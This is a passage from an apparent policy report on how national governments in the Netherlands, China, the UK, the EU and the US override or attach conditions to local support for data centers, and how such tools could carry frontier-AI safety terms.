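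Political abuse is the more serious worry. A minister who can cancel agreements for conflicting with an unwritten policy can punish a state government run by a rival party. All four agreements that Payne canceled belonged to Victoria, whose Labor government opposed her party. The Belt and Road agreements did conflict with federal policy, so canceling them was defensible. But Victoria had little protection against an unjustified cancellation, because the Act lets the minister decide without giving the state a fair hearing.

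An American president could do more harm with a power like that. The administration that threatened states' broadband money could also delay data centers in states whose AI laws it dislikes, or approve a friendly company's site despite bad findings. Congress could limit the danger by writing a narrow test, requiring reasons for each decision, and letting companies and states challenge decisions in court. But the reviewers still would not be independent of the White House, given its reported requests to the testing center's staff.

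Secrecy was the main grievance in Grand Forks. The council never learned what the Air Force feared, and Fufeng was shown no evidence it could respond to. A federal appeals court addressed this problem in 2014. Two years earlier, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm sites near a Navy training range in Oregon. The court ruled that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. A data center rule could give companies the same right from the start, and give the state and county a written summary.

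Most local officials still could not see classified evidence. Governors can receive classified briefings, and Congress could provide for one in each contested case. The governor could then tell the county whether the evidence was persuasive, but nothing more. Residents at a public hearing would still have to trust people who know more than they do, but they would get the answer before the council signed an agreement and started laying pipes.

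## The Netherlands and China: national governments that overrode or steered local data center support

The US Air Force had no power to stop the corn mill in Grand Forks, so it had to persuade the city council. By contrast, the Dutch government can annul a municipality's decision or dictate what its zoning plans allow, and China's central government can give local governments orders. Both governments have intervened over data centers that local officials wanted. Official letters and decrees document the Dutch intervention in detail, but the account of the Chinese one comes from unnamed sources.

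### Zeewolde's deal with Meta

Zeewolde is a small municipality east of Amsterdam, on farmland reclaimed from the sea. In September 2020 it agreed with Meta to study whether a very large data center would be feasible there, according to a contract summary from the municipality (Gemeente Zeewolde). Meta acted through a company called Polder Networks. In March 2021 the mayor and aldermen made some of the project's documents secret, as Gemeente Zeewolde (2024) explained in response to a request to release them.

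Zeewolde's support consisted mainly of land. The council would rezone the site from farming to industry, and the municipality would buy the national government's part and make it available for the project. On December 16, 2021, the council approved the zoning plan 11 to 8. The plan covered just over 200 hectares (about 500 acres), including 166 for the data center, according to Gemeente Zeewolde's *Bestemmingsplan Trekkersveld IV* (2022). Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported strong resistance from residents, farmers and environmental groups. Critics thought the project would use too much energy and water for the few jobs it offered.

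One day before the vote, the four parties forming the next national government published their coalition agreement. They wrote that the largest data centers, which the industry calls "hyperscale", took a disproportionate share of the country's renewable energy relative to their social and economic value. They promised more national control over permits.

### The State as landowner

The State's real estate agency, the Rijksvastgoedbedrijf, leased its part of the site to farmers. Selling the land was a private-law transaction, so the State could set terms as any owner can. It had done so in August 2021, four months before the council voted. In Rijksvastgoedbedrijf's *Verzoek tot verkoop rijksgronden voor realisatie datacenter* (2021), State Secretary Raymond Knops named three conditions and added a request:

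- The data center had to use as little energy as possible and be as sustainable as possible. The letter cited a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 as the standard for the most efficient sites, which means 10 units of electricity for cooling and other overhead for every 100 that the computers use.
- Its roofs, walls and grounds had to generate as much solar power as possible.
- Its cooling had to use very little drinking water and rely mainly on stored rainwater.
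- The municipality should start work on a heating network that would use the data center's waste heat.

Knops wanted the conditions written into agreements with penalties. He promised that the State would sell if TNO, a Dutch research institute, found that a new design met the conditions.

Zeewolde submitted its revised plan in March 2022. TNO concluded that the data center was energy-efficient for the time being and used no drinking water for cooling, but that it wasn't as sustainable as possible and didn't make full use of its roofs, walls and grounds for solar power. The plan for waste heat was too vague to judge. On June 10, Hugo de Jonge, the minister for housing and spatial planning, told the municipality that the State couldn't sell the land on the basis of that report (Rijksvastgoedbedrijf's *Toetsing datacenter Zeewolde* (2022)).

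Almost any design can fail a standard of "as much as possible", and De Jonge had already told senators he opposed the project. But TNO's findings gave him a specific reason to refuse, which the Air Force never gave the Grand Forks council. The State also had an unusually strong position as a seller because the project needed its land.

### The 2022 freeze

On February 16, 2022, De Jonge froze new hyperscale data centers almost everywhere in the country. He used Article 4.3 of the Spatial Planning Act, which lets the national government set rules for municipal zoning plans when national interests require it, and announce that it is preparing such rules. After an announcement, municipalities must put new building applications for the projects concerned on hold. The announcement lasts nine months at most, and nobody can appeal it.

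Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022) defined a hyperscale data center as one that covers more than 10 hectares and has an electrical capacity of at least 70 megawatts. Minister De Jonge cited scarce land and the centers' heavy use of energy and the national grid. He exempted the municipalities of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland from the decision because national policy already preferred them for such sites.

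De Jonge told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that the freeze would not affect Zeewolde. He was only partly right. Companies that had applied for permits before February 16 could continue, but the freeze also banned rezoning land for hyperscale data centers. In June the State's lawyers advised him that this ban did block the Zeewolde plots until mid-November, as he reported in a letter to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening*, 2022).

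Political opposition grew in the meantime. In December 2021 the Senate had asked the government to suspend the land sale until it had a new policy. In March 2022 opponents of the data center won a majority on Zeewolde's council, and the Senate passed a second motion asking the government to use its public powers to block the plan. Computable reported that Meta paused the project about fifteen minutes after a majority of the lower house also came out against it. Meta abandoned the project at the end of June, less than three weeks after the State refused to sell the land.

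These events came so close together that nobody can say which one led Meta to withdraw. Meta paused before it knew the result of TNO's review, so the refusal to sell can't have caused the pause. The refusal may have caused the withdrawal, but by then Meta also faced opposition from the council and both houses of parliament.

### Why the government didn't annul the plan

The Dutch constitution lets the Crown (the king and ministers together) annul a municipal decision that conflicts with the law or the public interest. This power is much broader than any the US federal government has over counties. Senators asked why the government hadn't used it, and De Jonge answered in December 2022 in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2022).

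He agreed that a hyperscale data center in Zeewolde was undesirable. But since 2010 the government had followed a policy of restraint in annulling municipal decisions, because the constitution also protects municipalities' freedom to look after the interests entrusted to them. To annul a plan in the public interest, ministers must explain what that interest is and why it outweighs the municipality's reasons. National policy can provide that explanation, but there was no clear national policy on hyperscale data centers when the council voted, and a rule that ministers wrote afterwards was not enough to undo the decision.

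De Jonge did not rule out annulling an older decision if an important new national interest arose. But he wrote that the government would then have to treat comparable businesses elsewhere the same way. A minister who annulled one data center's zoning because of its grid use would have to look at every other plan that allowed something similar.

A government that wanted to stop a local deal because of frontier AI risk would face the same timing problem. The Dutch coalition parties criticized hyperscale data centers a day before Zeewolde's vote, but the criticism was a sentence in their coalition agreement and not yet policy. Officials would need to publish their standard before local governments signed, or have a power that takes effect at once, like the freeze.

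The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for zoning disputes, ruled on the plan in September 2023. Objectors, including the farmers' organization LTO Noord, had argued that it wasn't feasible because the State owned much of the land. The plan depended on a national decision that Zeewolde hadn't secured. The court found that the municipal council couldn't simply assume the plan would work, since the State wasn't a party to the agreement between the municipality, the province and Polder Networks (Computable (2023)).

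### The lasting rule

De Jonge renewed the freeze twice, and a permanent rule replaced it on January 1, 2024. Under it, municipal plans may allow new hyperscale data centers only at designated locations in Het Hogeland, in the far north, and Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam. Municipalities whose plans already allowed one elsewhere had to change them. A municipality outside those two can ask for an exemption, which three ministers must agree to.

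At the designated locations, provinces and municipalities still decide whether to accept a data center and on what terms. The national government can therefore block a data center that local governments support, but it doesn't overrule them when they reject one.

The explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023) gives land, electricity and water as reasons for the decree. It adds that the government wanted to stop municipalities and provinces from competing for hyperscale data centers, since one in the Netherlands serves all of northwestern Europe and isn't tied to a particular municipality. No US federal rule limits the similar competition between Louisiana and its neighbors.

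Under the size test, a site counts as hyperscale only if it passes both the power and land thresholds. The government assumed a single-story building, for which 70 megawatts corresponds to about 10 hectares of built area. It acknowledged in the note that a taller building could use more power on less land and so fall outside the rule.

A project in Amsterdam does this. Microsoft is to use three data center towers there with a combined capacity of 99 megawatts. Their built area is 2.2 hectares, according to Ministerie van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening's *Nota ter akkoord op beantwoording schriftelijke vragen* (2026), an internal memo that the ministry published. That is 45 megawatts per hectare, more than six times the density on which the rule is based. At that density, a company could build a 400-megawatt site on less than nine hectares without triggering the rule. The city also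 issued the main building permit in 2020, before any national rule existed.

The lower house adopted a motion by Pieter Grinwis asking the government to tighten the criteria because "de facto" hyperscale data centers were coming to Amsterdam and Lelystad (Tweede Kamer's *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* (2026)). The motion may have come too late for many of them, since Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* reported that at least seven very large sites already had permits, four of them near Schiphol airport.

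In August 2026 the Dutch government said it was exploring tighter criteria as part of a national approach it promised for the autumn. On October 21, State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts told parliament that the government also wanted stricter European rules on data centers' energy and water use (Hartholt 2026, *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters*). European rules would reduce the risk that a company avoids Dutch limits by building in Germany or Belgium.

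### What the Dutch government knows about the computers' use

Two members of parliament asked in January 2026 what Microsoft would use the Amsterdam towers for, and whether the Israeli military might store data there. The government answered that it had no information (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). Data center customers don't have to tell the Dutch authorities what they use the servers for or what kind of data they process.

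Like a county in the United States, the Dutch government may therefore not know what a data center is used for, despite its strong powers over municipalities. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about 45 megawatts of 2022 chips could train a model above New York's threshold in 90 days. The Amsterdam site will have more than twice that capacity, and the Dutch rule gives the government no way to find out if a developer uses it to train such a model.

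Members of parliament asked about "AI gigafactories", the European Union's term for very large facilities that develop and run advanced models. Aerdts replied in Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts (Economische Zaken en Klimaat)* (2026) that the hyperscale rule applies to them if they pass the size test, which counts only built area and electrical capacity. She saw a conflict between their demand for power and the crowded grid, but she wanted the Netherlands to have them so that Europe could train its own models and depend less on other countries. The exchange didn't cover the possibility that the models themselves could be dangerous.

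### China's order on domestic chips

Chinese local governments also compete for data centers by offering computing subsidies and cheap electricity. Beijing has tried to influence what equipment those data centers use. On November 5, 2025, Reuters reported that the central government had issued guidance requiring new data center projects that had received any state money to use only AI chips made in China.

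According to the report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. They would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to investingLive's summary in *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres* (2025).

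Reuters relied on two unnamed people. Many outlets ran the story, but they were repeating Reuters, so they don't corroborate it. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force but describes it as "reportedly" imposed by the government. The entry dates from the day of the story, so it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

Compliance is also hard to judge. investingLive noted that the American company Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, but that had happened by the time the story appeared, so it doesn't measure how well the order worked. It is unclear how many projects removed foreign chips or who paid for the replacements.

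If the report is accurate, the order attaches a national condition to local subsidies. Suppose a city gives 50 million yuan to a data center that costs 1 billion yuan (invented figures). The city has paid for 5% of the project, but the national condition applies to all its chips because the project has received "any" state funds. A company that wanted Nvidia chips would have to refuse the money. Reuters' wording suggests that local grants count as state funds. It is less clear whether electricity discounts count, which matters to local officials because a broad reading would cover sites that never received a payment.

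The 30% line settles how new terms apply to projects already under way, which Louisiana left unclear in Meta's case. Under the reported order, a project that is 25% finished must change its chips, while one that is 40% finished gets an individual review. The Dutch government used a date instead, letting companies that had applied for permits before the freeze continue. A percentage threshold covers projects that have barely started, but somebody has to measure progress, and builders have an incentive to exaggerate it.

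Of these cases, the Chinese order comes closest to a national safety condition on local support, because it concerns the equipment inside a subsidized building. A government could use the same structure for frontier AI by requiring developers at any subsidized site to pass a national test. The US Congress could attach that condition only to federal money. Beijing's reported purpose was industrial, to create demand for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and reduce reliance on American ones.

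### British ministers and rejected data centers

British ministers have overridden local governments to get data centers built. When an English council refuses planning permission, the developer can appeal, and the housing secretary may take over the decision. After Labour won the 2024 election, Housing Secretary Angela Rayner took over three data center appeals in the Green Belt, the protected land around cities (Francis Taylor Building's *Hyperscale Data Centre Approval on Grey Belt Site in Hertfordshire* (2025)). She approved all three, at Court Lane in December 2024, Abbots Langley in May 2025 and Woodlands Park in July 2025. The previous government had dismissed a larger version of the Woodlands Park project in 2023, according to the UK government's decision letter. Labour had since designated data centers as critical national infrastructure and made it easier to build on some Green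 Belt land, which it calls "grey belt". Rayner put Woodlands Park in that category and gave no weight to harm to the Green Belt (Jones Day's *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts* (2025)). Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, then challenged the approval in court. The government conceded that it should not have approved the site without commitments from the developer to reduce its environmental impact, according to the law firm Leigh Day. It also accepted that its decision on whether the project needed a full environmental assessment contained a "serious logical error", but the developer continued to defend its permission (Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*).

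### Land, chips and growth

The Dutch government wanted to save land and power for housing, farming and nature. The Chinese government reportedly wanted a market for its own chips, and the British government wanted more data centers as part of its plan for economic growth. None of them appears to have invoked frontier AI risk. The evidence is firmest for the Netherlands, where the housing minister told parliament in April 2026 that the reason for the rule was data centers' effect on land and energy. Reuters reported no safety motive for the Chinese order. In the British cases, the published disputes were about protected land and the environment.

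| | Netherlands | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| National instrument | Binding rule for municipal zoning plans; refusal to sell State land | Condition on projects that receive state money | Minister takes over planning appeals |
| Effect on the local decision | Forbids most approvals | Leaves the project in place but changes its equipment | Replaces a refusal with an approval |
| Quality of the evidence | Official letters and decrees | One news report with two unnamed sources | Official decisions, one of which the government later called flawed |
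| Could it include a term on frontier AI? | Difficult in a zoning rule, easier in a land sale | Yes, by changing the condition | Difficult, because planning conditions must concern the use of land |

When Rayner overruled Buckinghamshire Council in the British Woodlands Park case, her department also became responsible for checking the project's environmental effects, and it did that badly. A national AI safety authority with the power to approve or reject data centers would need enough staff to examine each one, or the courts could undo its decisions too.

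The Zeewolde land sale would be the easiest of these measures to adapt. As the landowner, the Dutch State set conditions, wanted penalties in the contract, and had TNO, a national research institute, check the plans before it would sell. A government could use the same steps to require that a data center protect models from theft and that any frontier developer using it submit to outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart could take TNO's role. The government would have to define a passing result, which Knops did not do. It would also need to lease the land or keep the penalties enforceable after a sale, because models change every few months and an owner has little leverage after selling. It could do this only where it owned land that the company needed.

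## EU State aid control and the US CHIPS Act: national terms on subsidies

The Dutch State owned land at the Zeewolde site, but a government that owns none can still set terms on the subsidy. In the European Union, public bodies may not pay most large subsidies until the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved them. The United States has no such system, but the CHIPS Act of 2022 offered federal money, with conditions, to companies that build chip factories.

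### From notification to recovery

Articles 107 and 108 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contain the EU's rules on State aid, which bind every public body, from small municipalities to finance ministries.

Support counts as State aid under Article 107 if it comes from public funds through a public decision, gives a business an advantage it couldn't get on the market, favors some companies over others, and both threatens competition and affects trade between EU countries. It doesn't have to be a grant. A municipality that sells a company land worth €20 million for €15 million (invented figures) has given it €5 million of aid. EU governments would have little reason to copy the American sales-tax exemption, because businesses in Europe can usually reclaim the value-added tax on their servers.

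A government that plans to give aid must notify the Commission. The national government sends the notification even when a municipality will pay, so national officials learn about the deal too. Article 108 forbids payment before the Commission decides, and a competitor can ask a national court to enforce the ban. The Commission has two months to make a first decision once it has all the information it needs. If it has doubts, it opens a formal investigation, which can take more than a year, and invites comments from other governments and companies.

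The Commission can't review every grant in 27 countries, so it doesn't examine aid of up to €300,000 to one company over three years. It has also issued regulations called block exemptions, which let governments give certain kinds of aid without notifying it first. For example, they allow support for investment in poorer regions, within set limits. Governments must publish awards above €100,000 made under the main block exemption.

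Aid that a government pays without the required approval is unlawful, whatever its merits. If the Commission then finds that it couldn't have approved the aid, it orders the government to recover the money with interest, going back up to ten years. Apple's case in Ireland went through these steps:

1. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland's tax authority issued rulings that approved how two Apple subsidiaries calculated their taxable profits in Ireland. Both companies were incorporated in Ireland but weren't resident there for tax. Ireland didn't notify the Commission.
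2. In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful aid, because they left profits from intellectual property licenses out of the companies' Irish tax bill. It put the benefit at €13 billion and ordered Ireland to collect it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024). The advantage had lasted from 1991 to 2014, but the order covered only 2004 to 2014, as The Irish Times' *EU top court ruling paves way for Apple to pay Ireland* (2024) reported.
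3. Ireland and Apple's subsidiaries sued. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the decision, finding that the Commission hadn't proved a selective advantage. The money stayed in an escrow account, out of both sides' reach, while the case continued.
4. On September 10, 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment and confirmed the Commission's decision.
5. Apple therefore owed €13.1 billion in tax and just over €1 billion in interest, according to eolas Magazine's *Apple must pay €14.1 billion to Ireland in ‘final judgement’ decision*.

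Ireland spent eight years in court fighting the order to collect this money from Apple. The Commission can make an unwilling government collect, whereas a clawback like Louisiana's works only if the state agency wants to use it. But the Commission has to find out about the aid first, and it ordered this recovery 25 years after Ireland's first tax ruling for Apple. The Irish Times calls the case a rare court victory for Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who failed in similar attempts over Fiat, Amazon and Starbucks.

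### A test about competition

The Apple dispute was about whether Ireland had favored one company, not whether Apple's products were safe. The Commission reviews planned aid in a similar way. Under Article 107(3)(c), which governments often rely on for industrial projects, it may approve aid that helps develop an economic activity or a region, provided the aid does not harm trade between EU countries to an extent contrary to the common interest.

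The Court of Justice explained these conditions in 2020 in *Austria v Commission*, a case about a British nuclear plant. Lexxion's commentary on the judgment, *The Common European Interest and the Environmental Impact of State Aid*, quotes the main passages. A government doesn't have to show that other EU countries share its aim, or that the market has failed to provide what it wants. The Commission is not allowed to speculate about the precedent it is setting or about other aid governments may plan later.

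If an EU government offered a company money to build a data center, the Commission would mainly ask whether the company needed the money, whether the amount was larger than necessary, and whether the project would take business away from other EU countries. It would have no reason to ask how the company tests its AI models. It also couldn't reject the aid on the grounds that ten more subsidized data centers might follow and speed up a race between developers.

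### Hinkley Point C and aid for unlawful activities

The British plant was Hinkley Point C in Somerset. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, offered its operator a contract that guaranteed the price of its electricity, compensation if the plant had to close early for political reasons, and a guarantee on its bonds. The price contract resembled the Maryland contract that the US Supreme Court struck down, but the Commission approved all three measures in 2014. Austria, which opposes nuclear power, challenged the approval in court. Member states very rarely challenge aid that another member state gives. Only one country supported Austria, while six supported the Commission.

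Austria argued that aid for a nuclear plant violated EU principles such as environmental protection and the rule that polluters pay. The lower court had dismissed this argument as irrelevant to nuclear energy. The Court of Justice disagreed on the law and held that the Commission may not approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental rules.

Austria still lost because the EU treaties let each country choose its own energy sources, and the broad principles it relied on couldn't rule out nuclear power in every case. Lexxion's *The Compatibility of State Aid with the Internal Market* quotes the lower court's remark that Austria hadn't named any specific environmental law that the project broke. A government or company that wants to block aid this way therefore needs a rule clear enough to show a violation.

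*The Hinkley Point C ruling* (2021), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, takes a much broader view, arguing that the judgment obliges the Commission to enforce the aims of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate program, when it reviews subsidies. This seems too ambitious, since the principles Austria invoked came from the treaties themselves and still weren't specific enough.

A second nuclear case clarified which breaches of other EU law the Commission must consider when it reviews aid. Hungary planned to pay for two reactors at its Paks site and had hired a Russian company to build them without inviting other bids. The Commission approved the aid in 2017 without properly examining whether the contract complied with EU procurement rules, and the Court annulled the approval in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission’s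 decision to approve aid*, 2025). The Commission must consider a breach if it arises from the activity that the aid pays for, from the aid itself or its object, or from something "inextricably linked" to that object. The construction contract was linked in this way because the aid consisted of giving the operator two finished reactors.

### Could a breach of the AI Act stop a subsidy?

The AI Act is EU law, so in principle the same reasoning applies to it. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

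The most promising duty for this purpose concerns security. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Suppose a government offers a developer €500 million for a data center to train its next frontier model, and the plans leave out basic protection against theft. The aid would pay for training in a building that lacks that protection, so a rival developer could argue that the Commission has to examine the breach before it approves the aid.

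This argument has three difficulties. First, the Commission reviews aid before construction starts, when the model doesn't exist and nobody has broken a duty concerning it, whereas in the Hungarian case the disputed contract was already in place. Second, the AI Act applies to developers that put models on the EU market, so it might not cover a company that trained a model in Europe and kept it for itself. Third, much data center aid would go to a landlord. If the landlord rents to 50 customers and one of them breaks the AI Act, it is hard to argue that the breach is inextricable from the aid.

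Conditional approval can partly solve the timing problem. After a formal investigation, the Commission may approve aid subject to conditions, and it can order recovery if the recipient later breaks them. It could require any frontier developer using the site to comply with the AI Act. The Commission would have to explain how this condition is relevant to approving the aid, because it may not use State aid control as a general tool for enforcing other laws. But the condition would fill the gap in Louisiana's agreements, and if the aid were large enough, a developer would have more to lose than under the AI Act's fines alone.

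The Commission is unusually well placed to try this because its competition department reviews State aid and its technology department houses the AI Office. Under the Commission's internal rules, a department preparing a decision must consult others with a legitimate interest in it. But no published procedure seems to require the competition department to ask the AI Office about a data center's developer, and there seems to be no public case of the two reviewing a developer together.

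In Paks, the Commission defended its approval partly by pointing to a separate inquiry into the construction contract, which it had closed without finding a breach. The Court held that this didn't explain why the contract was lawful. Similarly, if the AI Office looked into a developer and closed the file, the competition department would probably need to give its own reasons before relying on the result.

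The planned AI gigafactories would be a natural place to start. National governments are to share the cost with the EU, and their share is normally State aid. The Commission could therefore ask for the AI Office's opinion on security while it can still withhold funding.

### The CHIPS Act: a local offer first, federal terms second

Congress provided $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act to support chip manufacturing and research in the United States, according to Orrick's *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022). It created a separate tax credit for chip factories. The Commerce Department awards the manufacturing grants.

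Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, a company could qualify for a grant only if it had "been offered a covered incentive". The U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* defines the term to cover offers from state or local governments, including money for training workers and any concession on land. Congress set no minimum value, so a county with little cash could help a company qualify by offering it a cheap site.

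The EU requires governments to justify a local subsidy, whereas the CHIPS Act requires a company to have been offered one to qualify for federal funding. This gave states and counties a stake in each project and probably encouraged them to bid against each other. As a safeguard, the Commerce Department may not approve a project unless the company has a plan that avoids using federal money to move an existing plant from one part of the country to another, though the department may make exceptions in the national interest. States can still pay for such a move themselves.

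The federal grant also came with duties that no county could have monitored:

- Commerce sets dates for starting and finishing the project, and recovers a growing share of the grant, up to all of it, if the company misses them.
- The company must repay the whole grant if it knowingly does joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company under the Chinese government's control, on technology that Commerce has told it is sensitive. Licensing the technology to such an entity has the same result.
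- For ten years, the company and its corporate group may not significantly expand their chipmaking capacity in China or certain other countries, apart from exceptions for older kinds of chips.

Under the ten-year rule, a company that plans a significant expansion must tell Commerce, which has 90 days to decide whether the expansion would break the agreement. If so, the company gets 45 days to prove that it has abandoned the plan. If the company doesn't, Commerce recovers the full grant, unless the two sides agree on measures that reduce the security risk.

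For example, a state and a county might offer a chipmaker $400 million in tax breaks, which makes it eligible for a federal grant, and Commerce then grants it $1 billion (invented figures). If the chipmaker starts building an advanced factory in China in the fourth year and refuses to stop, it has to repay the $1 billion but keeps the $400 million, because nothing in the federal rules ends a local tax break when Commerce recovers a grant. The state would need its own clause to end the tax break too.

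The constitutional limits on conditions Congress attaches to grants to states didn't apply to the federal terms, because the company received the money and signed the agreement. The terms also covered the company's conduct abroad, which a state could hardly have policed. The local government didn't have to understand chip technology or enforce anything.

Contract terms depend on the government's willingness to enforce them. Congress let the Commerce Department waive the penalties for delays beyond a company's control. In August 2025 the Trump administration went further and renegotiated with Intel. Intel announced that the government would take a stake of almost 10% in the company, financed mostly with grants Intel hadn't yet received, and that the clawback terms on $2.2 billion it had already received would end.

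### A CHIPS model for data centers

Congress could use the same structure for frontier AI and close the gap in the chipmaker example by redefining the local offer. If "covered incentives" included only tax breaks that end when a developer breaks its federal agreement, states that wanted their projects to qualify would add that condition themselves. Because Congress would have asked for it, the condition would also be legally safer than one a state invented on its own, which might be struck down as Wisconsin's penalty for breaking federal labor law was. The table shows what the other terms might become, though none of these equivalents comes from a pending bill.

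| CHIPS Act term | Possible equivalent for a frontier AI data center |
|---|---|
| A state or local offer before the company can apply | A local offer that ends if the developer breaks its federal agreement |
| No joint research on sensitive technology with foreign entities of concern | No transfer of model weights to those entities |
| Notice of planned expansion in China, with 90 days for a decision | Notice of a planned frontier training run, with a shorter deadline |
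| 45 days to prove that an expansion has stopped | 45 days to fix a security failure |
| Repayment of the full grant | Repayment of the federal support, and the end of the local tax break |

The main weakness is that developers may not need the money. Meta is building Hyperion without any comparable federal grant, so Congress would have to attach the terms to something developers already want, such as bonus depreciation. By the earlier rough estimate, that is worth about $290 million on a $10 billion equipment purchase. A company might accept security terms for that amount, but probably not a rule that delayed its most important model by several months.

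### Security terms on federal land

The federal government came closer to linking data center support with frontier AI in January 2025. Six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their own land that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Companies would compete for the sites and have to describe the AI training they planned to do there. Construction was meant to start by January 1, 2026, and the sites were meant to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

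Biden asked the departments to put these terms into the leases, as far as the law allowed:

- The company would follow security standards that protected everything at the site, including model weights. Commerce's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's federal testing center, would help choose the standards.
- The data center's owner or operator would sign an agreement with the institute to help it evaluate the models that anyone developed, ran or stored there, including for national security risks.
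- The company would report who had invested in the site and its models, and would limit the role of investors whom either department considered a security risk.
- The company would take part in regular government assessments of what the models meant for national security.

Louisiana, New York and the Dutch government all left out terms like the agreement on model evaluations. The agreement also covered models that were only run at the site, so a company couldn't escape it by training them elsewhere. But Biden set no passing score for the tests and didn't say what would happen if a model was found dangerous. A company could also avoid all the terms by building on private land, where states were offering tax breaks without such conditions.

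Biden also told the Energy Department to help state utility commissions, which are among the granting bodies, design electricity rates that would keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. The institute had no similar instruction to help states with questions about the models.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days. The next day, the Energy Department announced the first four sites it had chosen for data centers, so it seems no company signed a lease containing Biden's terms. The departments can still ask for those terms when they negotiate as landowners, but they no longer have instructions to do so.

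Trump made the revocation in an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that also launched an initiative to support large data center projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. Federal officials may therefore still be able to offer support in return for security terms, as Commerce did with chipmakers. Trump asked only that the support be consistent with protecting national security, which leaves officials free to require many security terms or almost none.

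### Why the United States has no general subsidy control

Congress could regulate state and local subsidies because it has power over interstate commerce. On March 10, 1999, David Minge, a Democratic representative from Minnesota, introduced the Distorting Subsidies Limitation Act. It would have put a federal tax on any business that benefited from a "targeted subsidy", meaning state or local support designed to make a business move to a place or stay there. It would also have ended the tax exemption for interest on bonds that paid for such subsidies. The bill had four cosponsors and went no further than the House Ways and Means Committee, according to ProPublica's *Distorting Subsidies Limitation Act of 1999*.

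For a while, opponents of subsidies were more successful in court. In 1998 the carmaker DaimlerChrysler agreed to build a plant in Toledo, Ohio, in return for benefits worth $280 million, including a credit against the state's franchise tax, which companies pay for doing business in Ohio. Taxpayers sued, as the Congressional Research Service's *State Investment Tax Credits, the Commerce Clause, and DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006) describes. They relied on the rule, which courts have drawn from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, that a state may not discriminate against business in other states.

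Suppose a company already owes Ohio $10 million in franchise tax and wants to buy new machines. A credit cuts its bill to $5 million if it installs them in Ohio, but it still owes Ohio the full $10 million if it installs them in Michigan. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the credit, holding that Ohio was using a tax companies already owed to pressure them into expanding there. The trial judge had found no discrimination, because investing in Michigan didn't raise a company's Ohio tax.

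In *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), the Supreme Court threw out the challenge to the credit without deciding whether the credit was legal, because the taxpayers who sued had no standing, the personal stake that a person needs to sue in federal court. Any loss to Ohio's budget affected all taxpayers alike, and nobody could know whether legislators would use the extra revenue to lower their taxes. Competitors that lose business because of a subsidy are now best placed to sue, but many of them also receive subsidies. The EU has no such gap, because the Commission can act on its own initiative and governments can go to court, as Austria did.

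A win for the challengers in *Cuno* might not have affected data centers much. The same appeals court upheld the plant's local property tax exemption, so county abatements would probably have survived. A sales-tax exemption for servers also differs from Ohio's credit, because a company that builds elsewhere never owes the tax. While the case was pending, members of Congress introduced a bill to authorize incentives like Ohio's, which suggests many of them wanted to protect subsidy competition. Every member represents a place that might win the next plant. The bill didn't pass, but after the Supreme Court's ruling the states no longer needed it.

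Minge's tax remains a useful design because the company would pay it, so Congress wouldn't have to order a state to do anything or forbid it to grant a tax break. If a county gave a data center a $40 million abatement, a 25% tax would take back $10 million, and a 100% tax would make the abatement worthless. Congress could apply the tax only to sites where a frontier developer had refused a federal safety test. Companies would have to report their local support on their federal tax returns, so the Treasury would have a record of these deals even in states that don't publish them.
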